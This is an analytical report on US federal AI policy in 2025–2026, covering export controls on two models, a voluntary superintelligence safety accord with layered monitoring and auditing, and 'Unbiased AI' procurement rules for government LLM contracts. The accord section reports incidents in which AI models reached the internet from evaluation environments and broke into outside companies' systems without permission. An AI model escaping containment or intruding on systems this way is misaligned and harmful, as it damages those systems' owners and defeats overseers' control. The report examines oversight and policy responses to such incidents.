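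Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed signing because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, and others in the technology industry. According to Newsday, Trump feared the order would weaken America's lead in technology. One draft gave the government 90 days for its review, but advisers got this cut to 30, according to the news aggregator Particle News (2026).

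In its fact sheet on the order, the White House contrasts this arrangement with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and argues that the government should work alongside leading AI companies. This argument has some merit, because a company may show more to officials who can't punish it for what they find, and a licensing system might favour the large firms that Vance was suspicious of. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He called the order an important step in the right direction, but wanted the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous systems.

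The scheme then became harder to judge. Officials went over a draft with the companies on 4 August. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had finalised the framework in August but still not published it. The cyber tests should stay secret because a developer could train a model to pass them, but there is less reason to hide what companies have agreed to do.

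### Export controls on two models

In the same month that Trump ruled out mandatory licensing under the new order, his administration used compulsion against Anthropic. Forlini reports that in June it put export controls on the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing its national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that users could expect the models back once the controls were lifted.

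This does not contradict the June order, at least on paper. Trump wrote only that nothing in the order's section on frontier models creates a licensing requirement, and the order did not change the Commerce Department's separate powers under export control law. But it changes what "voluntary" means in practice, because a developer deciding whether to show the government its next model knows that officials have already taken two models off the market. Forlini writes that the government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had given officials early access to a cyber model. Those companies might have cooperated anyway. But PPC Land (2026), citing CNBC, reports that even before the June order, Anthropic had told the European Commission it needed US permission to share Mythos.

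The episode shows that the federal government can stop a model when it is worried enough about security. It did so case by case, without a published standard that other developers could use to judge whether their models might be stopped too.

### AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies

After the June order, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It replaces NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on the same subject, which the White House says burdened the agencies with ideological mandates and left them dependent on single suppliers. Trump tells the agencies to adopt commercial AI faster and make sure the systems they use are robust, steerable and controllable. He also orders an updated directive on autonomy in weapons.

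"Control" has a second meaning in the memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no outside organisation can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This provision concerns the supplier rather than the model, and it is consistent with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use for "any lawful purpose". Even so, the memorandum is one of the few federal policies that require AI systems to be controllable, though it covers only the government's own systems.

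### The accord of September 2026

A run of incidents in the summer of 2026 brought loss of control to the centre of federal policy. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic later confirmed that its models had broken into outside systems three times. By the end of September Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In Anthropic's cases, Claude models reached the internet from the company's evaluation environments and then entered other organisations' systems without permission.

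On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting on the testing framework, was not among them. The accord calls for what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes as "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino describes each of them:

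- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
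- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with problems.

Banks use a similar structure, and it is sensible, though limited. A team under pressure to release a model judges its own safeguards poorly, so the structure adds people with less to gain from the release. It also calls for companies to monitor models during training, when they could have found several of the summer's problems, whereas the June order begins with access to a nearly finished product.

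The accord gives outsiders no way to check that a company has kept its word. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it, and noted that companies apparently can choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. An auditor whom the company picks and pays, and whose report stays private, has little reason to be harsh. Basu points to a same-day New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, a second internal team might have been ignored too, and it would have fallen to the outside auditor and the board committee to make the company act.

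The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks, who now advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA followed it with more practical advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies ask developers to notify the government when an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction during training or testing. This advice is also voluntary, so officials may still learn of an incident from the news.

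### What the policies cover in late 2026

The table shows which risks these measures cover. "By law" includes orders that bind only federal agencies and older laws that do not mention AI.

| Risk | By law | By voluntary arrangement | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminal law on hacking and fraud; export controls, used on two models in June 2026; binding directives on agencies' own defences | Pre-release access under Executive Order 14409; testing by the Center; the accord | No general duty to test a model or delay its release |
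| Biological and chemical weapons | Criminal law on making or using such weapons; the Action Plan proposed compulsory DNA screening for federally funded research | Testing by the Center; the accord | Outside the threshold in Executive Order 14409 |
| Loss of control | NSPM-11, for military and intelligence systems only | The accord; the October guidance; research under the Action Plan | No duty on developers to report incidents or contain models |
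| Discrimination | Civil rights law; M-25-21, for agencies' own high-impact systems | NIST's 2023 framework, now under revision | Absent from the Center's tasks and the accord's listed risks |
| Misinformation | No general rule; fraud law covers some deception | None beyond the current NIST texts | Dropped as a federal aim, apart from foreign influence |

For cyberattacks, Trump relied on existing laws. In the June order, he told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That helps against criminals who use a model as a tool. Its effect is less clear when a model breaks into a company's systems during a test without anyone intending it, because criminal law usually depends on what a person knew or meant to do.

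The US government still works on biological and chemical risk, mainly through testing. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Better methods would measure what question-and-answer tests such as DualChem do not.

Discrimination by AI is still illegal, but the federal government has made some of it a low enforcement priority. An employer who uses AI to reject older applicants breaks the same law as one who does it by hand, and nothing Trump signed in these two years repealed that law. When a hiring model disadvantages a group, however, the cause is usually patterns in its training data, not anyone's intent. The legal claim for such cases is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effect, even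 without a discriminatory motive. In April 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Private plaintiffs can still sue under several statutes, but they often cannot see how the system works. Regulators still give AI some scrutiny in these settings. The bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions, with a part on compliance.

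### A change of name or of substance?

On one reading, "security" is just a new name for the serious part of safety. The table's first three rows mostly support this reading, because they match the dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use model, and Trump's officials now work on all three. Techdirt, a technology blog hostile to the administration, comes close to the same conclusion. Its *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) describes the plan for companies to hand over top models for review as more or less the one Biden's officials worked out in 2023.

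Biden used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from AI developers, while Trump asks companies to take part voluntarily. The loss of compulsory reporting is real but smaller than it sounds, because the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it when Biden left office.

The reading also depends on which risks count as serious. In 2024 the government's own advisers could fairly call the evidence for catastrophic AI risks largely speculative. After the summer of 2026, that no longer described the evidence for AI systems breaking into computers without instruction, so the case for putting security first is stronger than it was when the administration made that choice. But this is a case for prioritizing security, and it doesn't show that being wrongly denied a loan by a faulty system is a lesser kind of harm, or that a government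 can't address both.

Britain also renamed its institute, a change that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, and that has largely been true of its work on loss of control. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and that December it published a report on trends in frontier models' capabilities.

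So a government can adopt the word "security" and still openly treat loss of control as a central subject. The US government kept it in 2025 as a research item justified by military reliability, and made it a priority only after models had broken into other companies' systems. The American change therefore went beyond the name, though the new name did not cause it. Britain's institute also relies on companies' cooperation, so it is a poor example for anyone who thinks voluntary testing is the main problem.

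The other reading, that the administration dropped real harms and left the rest voluntary, is largely right but incomplete. Federal AI policy no longer aims to address discrimination and misinformation, though older laws still apply. Most of what remains is voluntary for developers, but the period before 2025 was less strict than this reading implies, since NIST's framework and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary then too. The reading also leaves out the export controls of June 2026, which were a harsher step against a particular model than any that Biden's officials took.

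A critic could reasonably reply that this makes matters worse. A reporting rule gives every company above a threshold the same duty, published in advance. Most companies now have no such duty, but officials can still take a model off the market without having to publish their reasons. Congress could change that by setting out in law when the government may delay a model and what a developer must show to get it released. The White House has instead pushed against state regulation. Its fact sheet on the June order lists as an achievement a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with varying state laws.

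## What must a model do to count as neutral under federal rules?

The administration left most AI safety work to voluntary agreements, but it set compulsory terms for companies that sell large language models (LLMs) to the government. Trump set these terms in Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which he signed on 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out. He told agencies to buy only LLMs developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, explained in memo M-26-04 how agencies should apply the principles.

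A vendor complies mainly by giving the agency information about its model and by not building in political judgments that users can't see. Neither document sets a pass-or-fail test for the model itself.

### What Trump objected to

The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), begins with a claim about reliability. Americans will depend on AI to learn skills and get information, and ideologies built into a model can make its output less accurate. Trump calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies. In AI, he defines it as including:

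- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how a model's output represents races and sexes
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

This definition mixes different kinds of complaint. Most people, whatever their politics, would object to a model that distorts facts or discriminates. But systemic racism and unconscious bias are ideas that scholars study and voters argue about, and a model can hardly discuss American history or hiring without them.

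Trump's order gives three examples of biased output. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, which matches the failure of Google's Gemini in February 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Only the first example is clearly about accuracy. The second is about unequal treatment, and the third is a strange moral judgment that facts can't disprove. The first two also concern images, although the order defines an LLM as a model that produces natural-language responses.

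### The two principles

The truth-seeking principle applies when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and indicate when reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Much of this is unrelated to politics, since a chatbot breaches the principle by inventing a court case as well as by misreporting a racial statistic.

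A literal reading of the principle would rule out every LLM on the market, because they all make factual errors. Trump allowed for this by telling the budget office to take account of "technical limitations". He also told agencies to buy models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests they should look at how a company built its model as well as individual answers.

The first of the neutrality principle's two sentences requires an LLM to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Under the second, the developer may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

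Because the second sentence covers only what developers do "intentionally", it excludes a political lean that a model picks up from its training data by accident. It is harder to say whether it covers a deliberate change that a developer makes for some other reason. Google, for example, meant to show a range of people but said it did not mean to produce false history. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advised Trump, called the result "100% intentional", according to an Associated Press report in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025). Trump says the developer trained the model to put DEI ahead of accuracy, so he appears to count a deliberate adjustment as bias even if the developer did not want the outcome.

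The rules are also awkward for a developer that finds an accidental political lean in its model. Correcting the lean requires an intentional judgment about where the political centre is, while leaving it alone probably doesn't count as an intentional judgment.

Under the allowance for judgments that users prompt, a speechwriter can ask for a one-sided argument for or against a tax cut, and the model may write it. The allowance for judgments that users can see goes further and lets a developer build in a political view if it is open about it. Trump told the budget office to let vendors meet this openness requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the AP that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda". That is a fair reading of the order's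 sentence about developers, but the sentence before it in the order still requires the model itself to be neutral and nonpartisan.

It is also unclear who must be able to see a disclosure. The principle refers to the end user, who might be a member of the public asking a government chatbot about benefits. A system prompt in a contracting officer's files is not "readily accessible" to that person, but the provision on disclosure names no audience.

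### The exception for national security systems

Trump asked for exceptions "as appropriate" for LLMs in national security systems. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, exempted all national security systems because other policies govern them, but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

The exemption depends on what the system does, not on which department buys it. It covers systems for intelligence and military operations, for example, but not everything the Pentagon buys. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent buyers in the armed services templates for applying the principles and noted that compliance is mandatory. The rules therefore probably apply to a chatbot that helps Army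 staff write routine letters, but not to a model inside an intelligence system.

Before M-26-04 came out, the Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) criticised the exception as "malleable" and warned that officials could use their discretion to pressure companies. Vought's blanket exemption removes some of that discretion, because officials no longer decide case by case whether to excuse a national security system.

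### What M-26-04 covers

Vought's memo repeats the two principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". In *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, Axios points out that the word "woke" appears only in the title of Trump's order, and compares the memo to how the government generally handles high-risk contracts.

The memo applies to any LLM that an agency buys, however the agency plans to use or modify it. If the LLM is part of a larger product, the agency has to ask about it too. Vought accepts that the two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, will not always matter equally. He expects truth-seeking to matter more for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

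For tools that generate images, voice or mixed media, agencies should use the memo "where practicable" to decide what documents to request. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the rules for image tools are looser than those for text, even though the order's complaints are specifically about images.

An agency that builds its own LLM must consider whether to apply the requirements, and Vought expects it to keep similar records. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should check these models before using them. The memo also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. For example, a company that repairs federal buildings can use a chatbot to tidy up its invoices without proving that the chatbot is neutral.

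### What a vendor has to hand over

An agency seeking to buy an LLM must ask the vendor for four things:

1. An acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product.
2. A model, system or data card. This is a summary document that often describes the training process, known risks and scores on standard tests. Vought notes that few vendors produce all three kinds.
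3. Resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides.
4. A way for users to give the vendor feedback on outputs that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough.

Most large developers already publish much of the required minimum, so it is easy to meet. It is also a weak check on political bias, because a company can write an acceptable use policy and a tutorial without revealing anything about how its model handles questions about abortion or immigration.

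An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that a public chatbot might. It can request system prompts, especially instructions for questions where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask what the safety filters block, how the vendor tests for bias, and what the tests found. One method Vought mentions is the prompt pair, in which a tester asks matching questions about, say, a Democratic and a Republican senator and compares the answers.

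A vendor may also have to disclose any training done abroad and any change made to meet the requirements of a government other than the federal one. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, takes such governments to include US states as well as foreign countries. A reseller may have to explain what it added to another company's model, such as its own filters or system prompt.

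The system prompt is the first document Trump names as a way to be open about ideological judgments, but Vought made it optional for agencies to request it. An agency that asks only for the minimum can therefore buy a model without seeing the instructions most likely to reveal a deliberate slant.

Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible. Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Agencies lose little by following this advice, because officials could not identify a model's political opinions by reading billions of numbers. The model's answers and the developer's instructions are much better evidence.

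### Who decides, and by when

Agencies must obtain enough information "to determine whether that LLM complies", but Vought's memo sets no method or score for deciding. Crowell notes that the memo does not forbid any particular LLM. This leaves room for products that work differently, as Trump wanted, but it also lets two agencies reach different conclusions from the same documents.

Agencies already word the requirement differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 2026 letter to its contracting staff, requires that a system's default answers not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless the user explicitly asks for a perspective. This test is stricter than Trump's because it covers accidental leanings as well as deliberate ones. It is also hard to apply literally,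 because "viewpoint" could include the belief that vaccines cause autism, which a truthful answer would disadvantage. By contrast, the October 2026 contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the government, mostly drops the neutrality language and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

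Any solicitation or order for an LLM after 11 December 2025 had to include the new terms. Where practicable, agencies should add them to existing contracts before using an option to extend. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for employees to report outputs that violate the principles. That process is separate from the vendor's feedback channel, so an agency does not have to rely on the vendor to learn of complaints.

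The Interior Department's policy, set out in *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026), took effect in January 2026, before the March deadline, and covers both new and existing contracts. The Energy Department's letter and the Pentagon's templates came after the deadline. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, but Trump's order has no end date.

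### Example: a chatbot told to favour diverse examples

Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to answer the public's questions about starting a small business. The vendor's system prompt includes the line "When you give examples of people, favour diverse ones."

The vendor can meet all four minimum requests without showing this line to the agency. A model card might mention it, but doesn't have to. Because the public will use the chatbot, the agency has good reason to ask for the fuller information, including the system prompt. If a reseller added the line to another company's model, the agency can ask about that change too. The Energy Department's clause would require the contractor to describe, on request, any system prompt that materially affects the model's behaviour.

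Whether the line breaches the principles depends on what the chatbot does with it and whether users can see it. The table gives the most likely reading of the order in five situations.

| Situation | Truth-seeking | Ideological neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot invents business owners of varied races for a sample plan; the line is hidden | No breach, since the owners are fictional | Possible breach |
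| It gives the same answer, but the user guide prints the line | No breach | Probably no breach, since users can see the line |
| A user asks for real examples of women who own farms, and the chatbot gives accurate ones | No breach | No breach, since the user asked |
| A user asks who founded a company, and the chatbot names the wrong person for the sake of variety | Breach, even if the line is public | Possible breach if the line is hidden |
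| The vendor removes the line, but the chatbot still gives varied examples because of its training data | No breach | Probably no breach, since nobody intended it |

The hidden line about fictional owners is the hard case. If "diverse" means a mix of industries and regions, few people would call the line ideological. If it means race and sex, the line closely fits Trump's definition of DEI, which includes manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's output. The vendor could answer that without the line, the chatbot would mostly describe one kind of owner, which is also a slant. Google gave a similar reason for its tuning, according to the AP, saying that untuned image systems tended to favour lighter-skinned people. Trump's order doesn't define unmanipulated representation, so an official would have to choose a baseline.

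The vendor's safest course is to publish the line where users will find it. But disclosing it doesn't excuse the wrong answer about the company's founder, because the exception for judgments users can see applies only to the neutrality principle, not to truth-seeking.

One bad answer would probably not end the contract. Vought links termination to a vendor's refusal to correct a problem, although the details depend on each agency's contract clauses.

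### The administration's case

Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market, but that as a buyer it must not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Under this argument, a company that dislikes the terms can still sell its product unchanged to everyone else.

The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives accuracy and trust as the other main grounds for the principles. It presents them as a way to protect the integrity of the information and services the government provides, and warns that ideological bias can erode public trust in AI. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) quotes a senior White House official describing the aim as accuracy and truthfulness, without "sacrificing those things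 due to an ideological bias".

The argument for the neutrality principle is good, especially about hidden instructions. Federal employees already use chatbots to summarise long reports, and a slanted summary could influence a decision without anyone noticing. People who ask a government chatbot for help often can't choose a different one. Americans expect civil servants to serve people of both parties, and it is reasonable to expect the same of software that does part of their job. Truth-seeking alone would not achieve this, because facts do not settle questions such as whether abortion should be legal, and the neutrality principle is most useful for those questions.

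The order and the fact sheet give little evidence of the problem they describe. Neither cites a case in which political bias in a model affected a federal service or decision. The fact sheet repeats two of the order's three examples and gives no data on public trust.

### Is the order itself partisan?

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that the order is not neutral because it rules out some left-leaning views but no right-leaning ones. Oremus (2025), in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, reports that Jain expected officials to treat any information about transgender care as "woke", a judgment that would itself express a point of view. Jain also raised the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to favour some opinions over others.

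The order's text gives this objection a lot of support. Trump names one ideology, all three of his examples are complaints conservatives had made, and the concepts he lists come from the left. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was open about the target, saying that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Sacks also credited Christopher Rufo, a conservative campaigner against DEI programmes, with helping to define "woke" for the order.

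Defenders reply that the binding part is more general than the introduction. The phrase "such as DEI" gives an example without limiting the rule, and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" does not specify a side. If the small-business chatbot had a hidden instruction to favour traditional families, the vendor would face the same question as it does over diverse examples. M-26-04 does not mention DEI as an offending ideology. A vendor can also satisfy much of the neutrality principle through disclosure, without changing its model's answers. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, told Oremus that despite the order's styling "the actual text is pretty reasonable". Arnold thought the order would turn out well if officials concentrated on disclosure, but would set a bad precedent if they used it for ideological pressure.

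The tests can cover faults that Trump did not list. In July 2025, shortly before he signed the order, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic conspiracy theories after xAI had deliberately instructed it to put "truth-seeking" ahead of political correctness. Because the theories were false, the output would fail the order's truth-seeking test, regardless of xAI's stated aim.

The text also partly resolves a question from Brookings, a think tank, about whether developers who work to reduce discrimination would now be too "woke" for federal contracts. Trump's definition of DEI counts discrimination by race or sex as a fault, and the Energy Department requires contractors to test for demographic bias as well as ideological bias. A developer that stops a hiring model from marking down women's applications should have little to fear from either text. A developer that does this by adjusting scores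 according to sex has more reason to worry, because an official could call the adjustment discrimination.

The defenders' reply is right about what the rules require, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. When officials have to decide what counts as "ideological", they will look to the order's stated purpose, where every example is of left-leaning ideology. Vought's memo leaves out DEI, but agencies must still follow the order, which includes it. The Brennan Center argues that the phrase "partisan or ideological judgments" is vague enough for agency leaders to use against whatever they dislike. Some on the right are concerned too. R Street, a free-market think tank that welcomed most of the AI Action Plan, thought the order raised the risk of government overreach. A future Democratic president could keep the general wording, replace the examples, and use the same power against models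 that lean right.

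## How are the neutrality rules enforced in contracts?

An agency can hold a vendor to the Unbiased AI Principles only through contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government buy through, and it spent most of 2026 writing standard terms for AI. Its early drafts repeated Trump's neutrality principle almost in full, but the version it issued at the end of September omits most of it.

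### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026 and another in March (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered every kind of AI system and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles. It kept Trump's example of DEI as an ideological dogma and the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments, but left out the exception for judgments that users can readily see. A vendor that openly published a slanted system prompt could therefore have complied with the order and still broken the contract.

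The March draft also banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had developed. It gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", much the same phrase that the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over. It also barred models from refusing a task because of their vendor's discretionary policies.

After contractors objected, GSA published a softer draft on 17 June. It removed the reference to DEI, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out, and limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract. But it kept the ban on refusals and was more specific about the ways a company must not slant a model, which included its choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents that the model looks up before it answers. Letson and colleagues note that the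 contractor or an integrator often writes the system prompts and selects the documents, so the draft put these companies at risk as well as the original developer.

GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the official notice of that draft, left open whether the agency would use formal rulemaking or a quicker route. GSA took the quicker route first, issuing the clause on 28 September as a class deviation, a departure from its acquisition regulation that it can apply at once to a whole category of contracts. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. A formal rule, with another round of public comment, is meant to follow, but GSA has set no dates.

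| Subject | March draft | June draft | Issued version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | Products the government buys in which an LLM is a material feature |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principle | Contractor must ensure that the LLM follows the principle | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual answers |
| Neutrality | No intentional partisan judgments; DEI named | Same ban, with methods listed; DEI not named | Ban removed; government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
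| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors "maximize" use of US-controlled LLMs | Foreign-control terms remain, with exceptions for some open-source AI |
| Cost of removing a system after termination | Vendor pays, with no cap | Capped at a percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

### What a vendor now has to do

The duty on outputs mostly concerns accuracy. A contractor must make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the LLM to give factual answers and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. It must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes the output more biased or less truthful.

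The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of the LLM "at any time", Will reports. The June draft had tied suspension to performance problems. The government's powers are broader than the contractor's duties. For instance, the issued clause no longer bans the small-business chatbot's hidden instruction to favour diverse examples, but an official could still decide that the examples are ideological and switch the chatbot off.

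In the March and June drafts, GSA did not have to show vendors its test questions. As with the cyber tests, secrecy stops developers from training for the test, but it also makes a finding of bias hard to contest. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring the government to disclose enough for the contractor to understand a termination decision and fix the problem.

Much of the clause concerns data. Both drafts gave the government ownership of whatever it put into the system and whatever came out, and barred contractors from training models on that material. The issued version also defines "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works. For example, a log showing that a defence office had suddenly begun asking about one country could be sensitive even without the questions themselves.

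The terms on foreign AI depend on how open a model is. A prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, must normally pass the clause's requirements to subcontractors. It does not have to pass on the foreign-control requirements for a "fully open" model, whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and data, or for other open-source components. This exception does not cover an "open-weight" model, whose developer publishes the weights but not the training code and data. The distinction makes sense if the worry is hidden influence, because outsiders can't inspect unpublished training data. But few leading developers publish their training data, so the exception may cover few of the models that agencies want.

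A prime contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If an agency ends the contract for cause, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system. In the March draft, a vendor was liable for those costs only if it breached the Unbiased AI Principles, so leaking government data would not have made it liable for them.

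### The companies' objections

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many were about responsibility for models built by someone else. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

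Nvidia, the chipmaker, objected that the publisher of an open model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, so it could not carry out the duties that the draft passed down to it. Nvidia argued that these duties would shut open models out of federal contracts. Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models. Both companies had signed a July letter defending open-weight models, which had more than 230 signatories.

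Contractors that only configure or use a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Coalition said these contractors also couldn't certify whether a model had been adjusted to comply with foreign law, because commercial developers typically don't share that information with customers. It wanted protection for contractors whose suppliers refused to cooperate.

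GSA granted much of this. It removed the ban on partisan judgments, so contractors no longer have to guarantee that models they didn't train will avoid them. Duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to Nvidia's request that obligations "follow the data". Contractors can use LLMs internally without triggering the clause, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. Their intellectual property is also safer, because the definition of protected background material now includes work they develop independently after the contract begins.

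GSA did not grant other requests. It did not withdraw the clause, and Palantir's challenge to its authority may return when formal rulemaking starts. Prime contractors remain responsible for implementing the clause, although the standard for vetting their subcontractors is now "best efforts". The Coalition had asked GSA to exclude AI features in commercial software, but the issued version expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had asked for a phased timetable, but GSA allowed three weeks before the clause became mandatory.

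Civil liberties groups had objected instead to the power the principles might give officials. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the shorter text left less room for "political weaponization", but still some room for an official to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was more worried about the testing power, because "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Both spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

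That article takes its title from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who was relieved that most references to the principles were gone. She took the change as a sign of how unworkable the requirement is, "both technically and contractually". She seems right about the drafting, but GSA cannot repeal an executive order. Agencies still have to buy models that comply with both principles, and vendors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. An agency that wants an enforceable promise of neutrality probably has to add its own terms to GSA's.

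### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October gives its buyers such terms. According to Harper, it has three templates. In the first, the office that needs the LLM selects the documents the vendor must provide. The second is wording for the solicitation that tells vendors what to submit, and the third is wording for the contract. Military organisations can adapt all three to the risk of a purchase, so buyers largely decide how much checking to do.

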